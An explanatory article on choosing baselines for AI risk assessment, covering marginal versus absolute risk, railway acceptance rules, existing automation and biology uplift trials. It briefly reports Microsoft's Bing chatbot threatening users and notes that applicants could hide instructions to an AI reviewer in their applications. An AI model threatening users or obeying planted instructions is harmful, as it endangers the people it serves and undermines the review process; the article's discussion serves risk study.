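# How existing automation sets the baseline for judging new AI risks

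## Reference points for risk, and how existing automation becomes one

People judge the risk of a new technology by comparing it with a baseline, or reference point. The baseline may be the workers who did the job before, the machines that do it now, conditions in an earlier year, or a regulator's limit on harm. For artificial intelligence (AI), it often includes automation that has been in use for decades, such as missiles that steer themselves, software that trades shares and programs that order the posts in a social media feed. The choice of baseline can determine whether a new system is judged acceptable.

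Suppose a manufacturer has good evidence that its automated car injures and kills fewer people per kilometre than human drivers do, but the car sometimes fails to recognise road workers and drives into them. Simon Burton, a safety engineer at the car-parts supplier Bosch, discusses this fault in the University of York's *How safe is safe enough?* (2020). An ethics report for the German transport ministry had recommended that automated cars do better on average than a human driver, a test that engineers call a positive risk balance. The car passes this test because most stretches of motorway have no road workers on them, so the fault barely changes the average. Burton also compares the car with what careful engineering could achieve. If existing standards and good practice would have produced a car much safer than the average driver, beating the average may not be enough, and the car can fail.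 One could also compare the car with whatever it replaces. Burton thinks this comparison has no settled result, because an engineer can say that the car replaces a human driver or argue that it is a new technology that replaces nothing.

"A human driver" can mean several different baselines. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines the positive risk balance against a "state of the art human-driven vehicle", which is presumably a harder test than the average driver in an average car. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) notes that the United Nations and European Union rules on automated driving both use human performance as the baseline, but only the EU text ties the comparison to the conditions for which the maker designed the system. This difference matters for a car that drives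 only on motorways, because humans also crash less per kilometre there. A count of injuries also leaves out some safety problems. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists cases of robotaxis blocking fire engines, passing stopped school buses or driving against the traffic, and treats them as safety incidents whether or not anyone got hurt.

### Absolute risk, marginal risk and six reference points

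Absolute risk is the total risk present, with nothing subtracted for what existed before. Marginal risk is a difference:

marginal risk = risk in a world with the new system − risk at a stated baseline

Marginal risk can be negative, and it has no value until someone states the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers marginal risk easier to measure than total risk. The catastrophes that people fear from advanced AI are rare, depend heavily on circumstances and have left little data, so nobody can reliably estimate the total. A comparison is easier because an evaluator can give one group of volunteers an AI model and another a search engine, set both the same task and measure how much better the first group does. This difference is called uplift.

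Six reference points come up again and again:

- Human performance, meaning the record of people who do the same task.
- The technology in use. Amazon's safety framework (its published policy on dangerous capabilities) looks for uplift beyond what public research or existing tools provide, and gives internet search as an example of such a tool. A search engine is then part of the baseline.
- A past date. An assessor might compare every new model with the models available in 2023, and go on using 2023 as the years pass.
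- The developer's own previous model. The British government's AI Security Institute did this in 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the company Anthropic.
- A competitor's model. Williams and colleagues call this unusual outside AI: it is hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. They do find something like it in research on dangerous viruses, where one more laboratory working on a virus that others already hold may add little risk, but there strict regulators watch over the whole field.
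- An absolute limit, which is a ceiling on total risk and involves no earlier system.

European railways have a limit of this last kind. *Is it safe enough?* (van Veen, 2014) explains that if the failure of a technical system could lead directly to a catastrophe, the operator need not reduce the risk further once failures occur no more than 10⁻⁹ times per operating hour, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous running.

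Among these reference points, the technology in use and the best rival model change whenever someone releases a new system, while a past date or an absolute limit stays fixed until someone deliberately changes it. Writers on AI risk make a related distinction between a pre-AI baseline, which is a world without modern AI systems, and a post-AI baseline, which is today's world, including the most risk-enabling models already available.

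### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, automation does some job for a whole country and causes 100 harms a year. A new system would replace it and cause 104. People caused 250 a year when they did the job, the figure at a fixed past date was 60, and a regulator has set an absolute limit of 80.

| Reference point | Harms a year | New system (104) compared with it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
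| Existing automation | 100 | 4% higher | Pass, if the rule allows a small rise |
| Humans doing the job | 250 | 58% lower | Pass |
| Fixed past date | 60 | 73% higher | Fail |
| Absolute limit | 80 | 24 harms over | Fail |

All four verdicts rest on the same forecast of 104 harms, so better testing of the new system would not reconcile them. An assessor who picks the reference point after seeing the forecast can reach either answer. Risk managers have long addressed this problem by setting the criteria first. *Risk Assessment*, by Haugen and Rausand, cites a Norwegian standard that requires an organisation to fix its acceptance criteria before starting the risk analysis. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) also places this step in the planning stage.

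The comparison with humans looks the most generous, but the benefit it shows depends on what happens if the regulator refuses approval. Approval prevents 146 harms a year if the job would otherwise go back to people, but adds four if the existing automation would continue. The existing automation also fails two of the tests, since its 100 harms are 20 over the limit and 67% above the level at the past date. A regulator who applies the limit only to new systems will block the one that causes 104 harms and leave the one that causes 100 running. The new system passes in the first row despite a 4% increase in harm, and a further 4% may be allowed next time, and the time after. The term "risk creep" refers to this worry.

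The result also depends on whether harm is measured per use or per year. Suppose the new system is cheaper, so people use it 10% more. Harm per use has then fallen by about 5%, even though the yearly total has risen. Spouge and Skjong (2015), in *Risk Acceptance Criteria and Risk Based Damage Stability*, a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency, found industries using each kind of measure. European railways in effect hold the risk to each traveller steady and let total deaths rise with traffic. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, aims to keep the number of accidents from rising however many flights there are. Spouge and Skjong call the aviation target very demanding because collisions tend to grow with the square of the traffic, so twice as many flights would be expected to produce four times as many collisions if nothing else changed. The invented system would pass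 a railway-style test without any tolerance but fail an aviation-style one.

### Three acceptance rules from safety engineering

Engineers had to turn such comparisons into rules long before modern AI. Three of the best-known rules come from transport and heavy industry. *Comparison of Risk Criteria in Safety-Critical Industries* (Knochenhauer, Persson and colleagues, 2010) links their use in railways to particular countries, with GAMAB in France, MEM in Germany and ALARP in the United Kingdom. CENELEC's draft European standard *Railway Applications* (2015) includes all three in an annex marked "informative", which means they are guidance, not requirements.

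GAMAB stands for *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good"; a close variant is GAME, "at least equivalent". It requires a new guided transport system to have an overall level of risk at least as good as that of any equivalent existing system. "Globally" means the risks are summed, so a supplier may accept more of one hazard in exchange for less of another. Knochenhauer and colleagues read "at least" as an implicit demand for progress. Spouge and Skjong agree that progress is the aim, but note that the rule does not guarantee it, because the result depends on which systems the assessor chooses for comparison. GAMAB is purely relative and does not allow even a small rise in risk, so the invented system fails with 104 harms against 100. It passes easily if the assessor names human workers as the existing system.

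MEM, minimum endogenous mortality, is a cap on the risk that any one technical system may impose on a person. Knochenhauer and colleagues give the derivation. The starting point is the rate of death from natural causes, such as illness, in the age group where it is lowest. In well-developed countries that is ages 5 to 15, with 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or two in every 10,000 people. The rule then assumes that each person lives with 20 technical systems at once and lets each system contribute 5% of that rate:

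0.05 × 2 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

This is one death a year per 100,000 people, or roughly 10⁻⁹ per person per hour. Haugen and Rausand give the same figures but define the starting rate differently. They count deaths from technology in a broad sense, including work, transport and sport, and leave out natural deaths. The cap is the same under both definitions, but the first allows a new railway to add a little to children's natural death rate, and the second to their death rate from existing technology.

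In practice, MEM is an absolute limit, because the assessor checks a system's risk against a fixed number and need not compare it with any rival system. If the harms in the invented example are deaths and eight million people bear the risk equally, the MEM cap is exactly 80 deaths a year. The weak point is the assumption that there are 20 systems. Twenty systems at the cap would together add 2 × 10⁻⁴, doubling the starting rate, and forty would triple it, even though each system complied with the rule.

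ALARP, which means "as low as reasonably practicable", combines fixed limits with a test of cost. Risk above the upper limit is intolerable whatever the benefits, and risk below the lower limit is broadly acceptable and needs no further work. Between the two, the operator must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would remove. The British upper limits, as Knochenhauer and colleagues report them, are 10⁻³ deaths per person per year for workers and 10⁻⁴ for the public, and the lower limit is 10⁻⁶. These limits are absolute, while the test between them compares the system with what the operator could reasonably do and gives no special weight to an existing system. With the same eight million people, the invented system's 104 deaths are 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ per person per year, which falls in the middle region. If a cheap software change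 would reduce the deaths to 90, the operator must make it, even though the system already does far better than human workers did.

None of these rules is easy to apply. Applying a limit requires an estimate of total risk, and Knochenhauer and colleagues observe that in nuclear power these estimates have mostly risen as analysts widened their studies and added detail. A plant can therefore move closer to its limit without any physical change. Relative tests also require data. Burton cites studies according to which a manufacturer would have to drive hundreds of millions or even billions of kilometres to show that a car is as safe as the average driver, and then do so again after every modification.

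### How a system in use becomes the yardstick

Under European railway law, an operator can show that a risk is acceptable in three ways: follow a code of practice, compare the system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. Van Veen calls the second fairly simple. The risk is acceptable if a similar system already exists and people widely regard it as safe enough. Van Veen's example is the station platform, which has been built in much the same way for more than 170 years. The law deals with changes to existing systems, and van Veen writes that "The premise is that the current situation is safe." The European Union (2013) calls for risk evaluation when a change in operations or new material brings new risks, so a system that stays the same does not trigger the process.

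Haugen and Rausand describe the same habit in general terms, as an approach that treats state-of-the-art technology as acceptable on the assumption that people should go on accepting the risks they already accept. Haugen and Rausand distinguish a tolerable risk, which people live with for some benefit while keeping it under review, from an acceptable one, which they are prepared to take more or less as it is. Spouge and Skjong report that regulators in Britain and the United States dislike the phrase "risk acceptance" because it implies that those who bear the risk have agreed to it. Long use of a system is stronger evidence that people tolerate it than that they ever considered whether to accept it.

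Regulators can also explicitly hold existing systems to looser standards than new ones. Knochenhauer and colleagues found that most countries with numerical safety criteria for both old and new nuclear reactors set stricter criteria for the new ones. Some regulators use the same number for both, but treat it as a limit for new plants and only as an objective for those already running.

### Three kinds of automation already in use

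Homing munitions are weapons that use their own sensors to steer to a target after launch. A seeker in the nose picks up heat, radar echoes, sound or reflected laser light and measures the direction to the target, and a guidance computer then turns the weapon. A common method, proportional navigation, sets the sideways acceleration at *a* = *N* × *V* × *ω*, where *V* is the speed at which the weapon closes on the target, *ω* is the rate at which the line of sight to the target rotates, and *N* is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the line of sight does not rotate while the distance shrinks, the weapon is on a collision course and does not need to turn. A person picks the target before launching most of these weapons, but some search for a target after launch within an area that a person has chosen. Germany and the United States both sank vessels in 1943 with torpedoes that steered towards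 propeller noise, and the heat-seeking Sidewinder missile entered American service in 1956.

In algorithmic trading, software decides the timing, price or size of orders with little or no human action. The program reads prices and orders from an exchange, applies its rules and sends orders back. The fastest systems do this within millionths of a second. Much of this work is routine. A pension fund that offered a million shares at once would push down the price it received, so an execution algorithm splits the order into small pieces and releases them through the day in line with normal trading volume. Other programs quote prices to buy and to sell at the same time and earn the difference. The New York Stock Exchange began to route orders electronically in 1976. Large investors were using computers to trade whole baskets of shares in the 1980s, and execution algorithms were ordinary tools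 on big trading desks by the mid-2000s.

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed or list. It starts from records of what people clicked, watched, bought or skipped. Collaborative filtering, an early method still in use, finds users with similar histories and suggests to each what the others liked. Large platforms generally use a quick filter to reduce millions of items to a few hundred, then a slower model to score each one. The score is often a weighted sum, such as *w*₁ × P(click) + *w*₂ × P(share) + *w*₃ × P(watch to the end), where each P is a predicted probability and the company sets the weights. What the user does next becomes training data, so the system partly shapes the behaviour it learns from. Researchers built a collaborative filter for online news groups in 1994, Amazon was recommending products this way by the end of that decade,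 and Facebook introduced its News Feed in 2006.

### The AI effect

Few people who use these systems think of them as AI, although AI researchers have long worked on prediction from data, search and automatic control. People tend to stop calling a technique AI once it works and becomes familiar, a pattern known as the "AI effect". The computer scientist Larry Tesler gave the best-known statement of it: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess programs, route planners and software that reads printed text all stopped counting as AI in this way.

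The effect changes how people judge a system's risk. They ask whether a technique is safe while they still call it AI, but once they call it software, or just "the feed", they tend to treat it as part of the baseline for judging the next one. It is less clear how far this applies in law, since a statute can define AI more broadly than everyday speech does. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, counts recommendations among the outputs of an AI system.

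People who agree on all of these facts still disagree about what to compare new AI with. Some would judge a new system by the risk it adds to the world as it is, including existing automation. Others would use the level of risk at a fixed date, or an absolute limit, so that the standard does not loosen as riskier systems come into use. Still others think older systems should not be exempt just because they are familiar, and that homing munitions, trading algorithms and recommender systems should face the same scrutiny as anything new.

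## The view that new AI should be judged by the risk it adds

A fraudster who wants to write convincing letters in a foreign language can already use a free translation website. If a regulator bans a new translation app that is no better than the website, the fraudster will use the website to send the same letters. The ban prevents no fraud, and travellers and shopkeepers who would have used the app lose it. This is the strongest argument for judging new AI by marginal risk. A regulator who looks only at the app's absolute risk may ban it anyway, because the app helps fraudsters.

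The argument depends on the new tool being a true substitute for the old one. An app that translates no better than the website may still lead to more fraud if it costs less, takes less skill or runs where nobody can monitor it. People who hold this view can accept this point, since the extra fraud is itself marginal risk.

The other main argument is about measurement. Williams and colleagues consider differences easier to estimate than totals, and a little algebra shows when they are right. The expected harm from one kind of misuse in a year is roughly

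harm = *n* × *p* × *d*

where *n* is the number of attempts, *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* is the damage from a success. For a rare catastrophe, nobody knows *n* or *d* with any confidence. But if a new tool changes only the chance of success, from *p*₀ to *p*₁, then the harm with the tool divided by the harm without it is *p*₁/*p*₀, and the unknown quantities cancel out. An evaluator can estimate this ratio by experiment without knowing how many people would ever attempt the crime. The cancellation fails if the tool also tempts more people to try. Nor does the ratio show how much the harm matters, since doubling a tiny risk may be trivial and raising a large one by a tenth may not be.

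### The marginal-risk framework

The method entered AI policy through a dispute about open foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses, like the models behind chatbots and image generators. It is open if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone can then run and alter a copy, and the developer can't see what people do with it or take it back. Proposals at the time included licensing developers and holding them liable for what users later did with their models. In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues warned that both would probably burden open developers most, and called marginal risk the critical question.

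Two months later, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned that question into a procedure, which became the usual starting point for work on marginal risk in AI policy. The paper defines marginal risk as the additional risk of misuse that open models pose to society, compared with closed models, older technology such as web search, or some other reference point.

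The procedure has six steps, adapted from the way computer-security engineers model threats. Kapoor and colleagues worked through them for automated vulnerability detection, in which software searches other software for flaws that an attacker could use:

1. Identify the threat. The analyst states who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to groups working for a state.
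2. Establish the risk that exists without open models. Attackers had automated this work long before. They used "fuzzing" tools, which feed a program large numbers of unusual inputs until it fails, and Metasploit, a free kit for testing security.
3. Describe the existing defences. Companies run the same tools on their own software and repair what they find. They also pay outsiders who report flaws, and arrange their protection in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.
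4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. In early 2024 the group knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. Closed models were not clearly safer, because a provider can watch its users but would struggle to tell an attacker from an engineer checking an employer's code.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to whatever is new. Language models had already widened the coverage of a popular fuzzing tool, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
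6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that improving models would not greatly shift the balance towards attackers.

The marginal risk came out low, in large part because the baseline already includes existing automation such as fuzzing tools. A model that does roughly what these tools do adds little risk.

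A new tool can still add risk when older tools already cause similar harm. Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to sexual images made by altering photographs of people without their consent. People had used Photoshop for this for years, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women. They still found a considerable marginal risk, because one person can adapt an open model to depict a particular individual, and others with no editing skill can then use it. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop. Defenders can do little about the ones already released, and have to concentrate on stopping the spread of the images and of models built to make them.

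The group also checked seven earlier studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. Those six could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk, though the gaps did not make them wrong. In a summary of the work, Stanford HAI, the institute that had published the earlier brief, uses a study from MIT to warn against leaving out the comparison with closed models or web search.

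A finding of low marginal risk can go out of date quickly. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) divides a cyberattack into seven stages and grades AI's effect on each, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale real-world use. Guo and colleagues found reports of real attackers using language models to look for vulnerabilities, and they expect AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. The computer scientist Dawn Song co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 one. The newer paper covers closed models as well as open ones, so it does not directly contradict the 2024 result, but it casts doubt on the assumptions in the earlier paper's sixth step. Guo and colleagues recommend repeating marginal-risk assessments continuously.

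An analyst who finds a marginal risk must still weigh it against the benefits of releasing a model and the downsides of withholding it, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework includes no method for doing so. They also acknowledge that it covers only the kinds of misuse that someone has already thought of.

### Whether the law should wait for the evidence

If nobody has properly measured the marginal risk of most kinds of misuse, lawmakers have to decide what to do in the meantime. *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024) argues that they should depart from existing law only once they understand the marginal risks of AI "relative to existing computer systems". Martin Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. He wrote the piece three months after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill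 on advanced AI models.

Casado argues that the policies governments have developed for computer systems over decades already apply to every new system, including AI systems. He thinks new law makes sense when a technology brings a danger that those policies cannot handle, as the internet did with worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Without such a danger, he says, new rules waste effort and may even weaken security, as with attempts to build backdoors into encryption. He also notes that many people thought OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet far more powerful models had since been in use for years with what he calls minimal effects on the threat landscape. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), has kept to this position. In its later plan for federal legislation, it asks that any new AI law clearly define the marginal risks it addresses.

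Casado uses "marginal risk" somewhat differently from the academics he draws on. Kapoor and colleagues treat it as an amount, so an increase in an old harm counts towards it. Casado defines it as "a new class of risk" that requires a fundamental shift in policy. If AI tripled ordinary fraud, the academics would record a large marginal risk, but there might be none under Casado's definition, because fraud is an old class of crime that existing law already forbids.

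*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Casado's argument and objects that a high standard of evidence delays action and can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to publish. Microsoft never issued a public report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are hard to measure leave less evidence, and an unprecedented disaster leaves none until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger*, for example, had completed nine successful missions before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. Tobacco and fossil-fuel interests used calls for more research to delay regulation.

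Casper and colleagues add that people who make such calls rarely say how much evidence would be enough. They are criticizing another group's proposal for research on marginal risk, but the criticism also applies to Casado, who does not explain how lawmakers would know that they had understood the risks. Fortune (2024) quotes Casado as saying, "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias". That bias is a reason to want evidence that companies and their investors do not control, though it does not make his argument wrong.

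The best reply uses a distinction from Casper and colleagues. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning certain releases. Process rules govern how developers work, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules, which impose little burden and produce the missing evidence. A supporter of the marginal view can therefore support requiring disclosure now and holding back bans until the evidence shows what risk a model adds. That gives up part of Casado's position, because a new duty to report already departs from existing law.

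A regulator could judge a model by the risk it adds and still put the burden on the developer to show that the increase is small. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily with its model Claude Opus 4, without waiting for proof that the model added risk. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company released the model with stronger safeguards because it "could no longer confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. Even this approach offers little protection against a danger that nobody has thought to test for, because its first sign may be an accident.

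### Comparing AI with a process that nobody has measured

Casado and his critics are arguing about evidence on AI, but there is often just as little evidence on whatever the AI would replace. In *MARIA*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, propose a way to compare the two anyway. The name stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, meaning without correct answers to mark a system's outputs against.

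They give four reasons why an organisation may not have these answers. Some answers can never be known. A bail court, for example, never learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Others come late, as when a supplier that passed every check is found years later to have committed fraud. Some cost too much. Three experts spending five hours on a document could reach a reliable verdict, but an organisation cannot afford that for every document. And some organisations could easily record how well their staff perform but prefer not to.

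Chen and colleagues therefore estimate only the difference in risk between the two systems, not the absolute risk of either. They split this difference into separate quantities, including safety, security, fairness, privacy and cost. Evaluators can't observe most of these directly, so they use three kinds of substitute measure. Predictability is how consistently a system answers a repeated or reworded question. Capability covers scores on standard tests, agreement with human reviewers, and speed. For "interaction dominance", the systems compete in automatically scored games, such as trying to persuade each other. An evaluator may rank one system above another only if it does no worse on any chosen dimension and better on at least one. If the results conflict, the evaluator reports that the two are incomparable.

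Their case study is an organisation in which two people independently score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria. If the weighted totals differ by more than a set amount, such as one point, a third person decides. The organisation wants to replace one of the first two reviewers with a language model. Chen and colleagues rescored each application ten times and also tested paraphrased and reordered versions. Human and AI reviewers both gave stable scores, but at systematically different levels. The AI generally agreed with people less than people agreed with each other, and using it changed how often the third reviewer was needed. There were early signs that it might favour large suppliers. Using the AI saved time, but it also created a new weakness, since applicants could hide instructions to the model in their applications.

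The comparison largely assumes that the old process is safe enough. Chen and colleagues note that ground truth is especially likely to be missing for long-standing systems "deemed safe by convention". People usually accept the outputs of such a system because it has not caused a major failure or because they have no better alternative, and they rarely measure its risks. Yet the case study assumes that the two human reviewers carry a tolerable level of risk. If those reviewers share a bias, an AI that repeats it will agree with them more often and so appear better. Measuring stability has a similar weakness, because a reviewer can make the same mistake ten times in a row. Evaluators can ask an expert to check critical or high-risk cases where human and AI disagree, but they will miss the cases that both get wrong in the same way. An organisation can use this method to learn how an AI would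 change its process, but it also needs some independent check on the existing process to find out whether the change is an improvement.

### Estimating the risk without language models first

Some analysts try to quantify the baseline. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate a pre-AI baseline, which is the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI, and subtract it from the estimated risk when attackers have a language model. The group works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, and has tested the method most thoroughly on cyberattacks.

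The modellers first choose a scenario, such as a particular kind of criminal attacking a particular kind of company. They break it down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage from a successful attack. They take baseline values for these quantities from historical attack rates, incident reports and case studies, and ask an expert in the field to review them. To test whether such a review catches errors, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three and so was clearly checking the numbers, but a test of one reviewer is limited evidence about others.

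The modellers then link the capabilities of language models to each quantity. They take a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and rank its tasks by difficulty. Experts estimate how likely attackers are to succeed at a particular stage if they have access to a model that can solve a given task but none harder. The experts answer alone, discuss their reasons, and answer again with a range for each estimate. A simulation then draws values from these ranges many times to produce a distribution for the total risk.

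An invented example shows why the modellers keep the quantities separate. Suppose that 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, that 5% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $1 million. With a language model, there are 60 groups making six attempts each, and 8% succeed:

without: 50 × 4 × 0.05 × $1 million = $10 million a year

with: 60 × 6 × 0.08 × $1 million = $28.8 million a year

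The marginal risk is $18.8 million a year. Each attack is 1.6 times as likely to succeed, but the harm has nearly tripled because there are also more attackers and each attacks more often. An experimenter who measured only the chance of success would put the increase at $6 million, about a third of the marginal risk.

The example also shows that differences are not always easier to estimate than totals. They are easier to estimate in an experiment on a single quantity. For the risk as a whole, the modellers have to estimate both totals to get the difference, so the difference is no more certain than the totals. The extra work does give a regulator a total to compare with an absolute limit.

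Murray and colleagues briefly add that there is no baseline for loss of control, meaning scenarios in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. This is probably because nobody could lose control of an advanced AI system before such systems existed, whereas criminals attacked computers long before language models, and an analyst can look up how often. If so, the baseline for loss of control is zero and the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, so supporters of the marginal view and supporters of an absolute limit would measure the same thing. An assessor could instead compare a new model with the models already in use, but would need to know how likely people are to lose control of those, and there are no past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate a rate.

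### How researchers measure uplift

The experts in these models use their judgement to estimate uplift. In an uplift trial, researchers measure part of it directly by giving an AI model to only one of two groups that otherwise have the same tools. Most public trials concern biology, where the feared harm is greatest. Some AI companies use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Anthropic ran a trial of this kind before it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) records that each group had eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reports that people using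 the Claude 4 models, and Opus 4 in particular, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. An experiment with a similar design in 2023 found no statistically significant difference.

The groups were small, and a good plan on paper is far from a working weapon. But Anthropic reported a result that went against its commercial interest, and outsiders did the grading. The company chose an internet-only group for comparison because it held that AI's usefulness should be measured against "the most easily accessible alternative".

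In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested more people on a wider range of problems, all answerable at a computer. The 57 participants had little or no experience with complex biology experiments. Ten people from fields such as philosophy and English answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without language models. The other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each, either with or without a language model. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

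On three of the four problem sets with expert scores, novices with models also beat experts who had the internet but no models. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes this result less striking. The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

Laboratory work gave a much less clear result. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and current language models. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without instructions or help from staff. The judges did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure was whether participants completed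 three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The model group did better on other measures. In the task of keeping a cell culture alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. When they pooled the results after the trial, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

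This trial is weak evidence that the models had no effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. So few participants did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The interval includes 1, meaning no change, but extends to 2.62, so the trial proves neither added risk nor safety. Whether the result justifies action therefore depends on whether the burden is to prove added risk or to prove safety.

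Several factors probably explain why the effect was 4.16-fold at the computer but 1.4-fold in the laboratory. Laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Participants also had trouble getting accurate answers from the models on the task that required genetic sequence analysis. The trial ended in August 2025, so it tested models that developers have since replaced, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate.

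### What the comparison group may use

The ordinary tools that researchers give to both groups are the baseline, and changing them can affect the result as much as changing the model. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot with eight people and found no uplift. The protocols were fairly basic, and everyone did surprisingly well, including the people who had only the internet, so the model had little room to help. The same limit applies to any trial that reports a ratio. If the internet group averages 50% on a test, no model can produce more than a twofold uplift. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, participants received the published paper on which the problem was based. The researchers think this probably narrowed the gap between the groups, because everyone started with the most important resource.

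Search engines now make this problem harder, because Google often places an AI-written answer, called an AI Overview, above its list of links. A person who "only uses the internet" may therefore be reading a language model's output. Both 2026 trials tried to keep such answers away from their internet groups. Zhang and colleagues had people search through Google's "Web" tab, which omits the overviews. Hong and colleagues blocked every known language-model tool on the participants' devices and on the network, though four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally.

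The invented figures below show what this choice can do. In every row, 20% of people succeed with the new model.

| What the comparison group may use | Success without the new model | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Printed textbooks | 4% | 5-fold |
| The internet without AI answers | 10% | 2-fold |
| The internet with AI answers in search | 16% | 1.25-fold |
| The best model already on sale | 19% | 1.05-fold |

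Removing AI answers from search results gives a trial a pre-AI baseline. The trial then measures what language models as a whole add to the older internet, and its results can be compared from year to year, but fewer and fewer people use the internet in that form. If researchers leave the answers in, they are using a post-AI baseline and measuring what the new model adds for someone searching today. Taken literally, Anthropic's rule about the most easily accessible alternative now favours leaving them in.

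If the comparison group can use the search engine's AI answers, uplift can fall while danger rises. Suppose the search engine improves until 20% of that group succeed. The new model then has no uplift, although twice as many people succeed as could with the older internet. A supporter of the marginal view would say this is the right result for a decision about the new model, because banning it would leave people with an equally useful search engine. As with the translation app, this argument holds for that one decision. But someone also had to decide whether to add AI answers to the search engine. If that decision was also based on a comparison with the tools of the day, each step may have looked small, which is why critics of the marginal view worry about risk creep.

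Researchers could report both comparisons by running a trial with three groups: one with the older internet, one with ordinary search and one with the new model. But such a trial would be expensive. Hong and colleagues calculated that they needed about 75 people in each group for eight weeks, even assuming that far more of them would finish than did.

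## The view that the standard should be a fixed date or an absolute limit

A new model can look harmless because the tools it is compared with have become more dangerous. Some critics of marginal risk would prevent this by comparing new models with the tools that existed on a fixed date. Others would set a limit on harm that applies however dangerous the existing tools are. Conditions on a fixed date become harder to reconstruct as time passes, which is the main problem with the first approach. The second is difficult mainly because somebody has to estimate the harm.

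### Comparing a model with the world before modern AI

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguished pre-AI baselines, such as a world with only 2023-level technology, from post-AI baselines, which include the riskiest models already available. Given the invented trial figures above, a developer could truthfully report either that its model doubled the success rate compared with an internet free of AI answers, or that it raised the rate by about a twentieth compared with the best model already on sale.

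Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that these do not consistently specify which baseline they use. Alaga and Chen worry about a shift towards post-AI baselines, because each model could then seem only slightly riskier than the last while the combined risk became unacceptable. In his post *marginal risk is bs*, David Krueger goes further and objects to making marginal risk an accepted concept.

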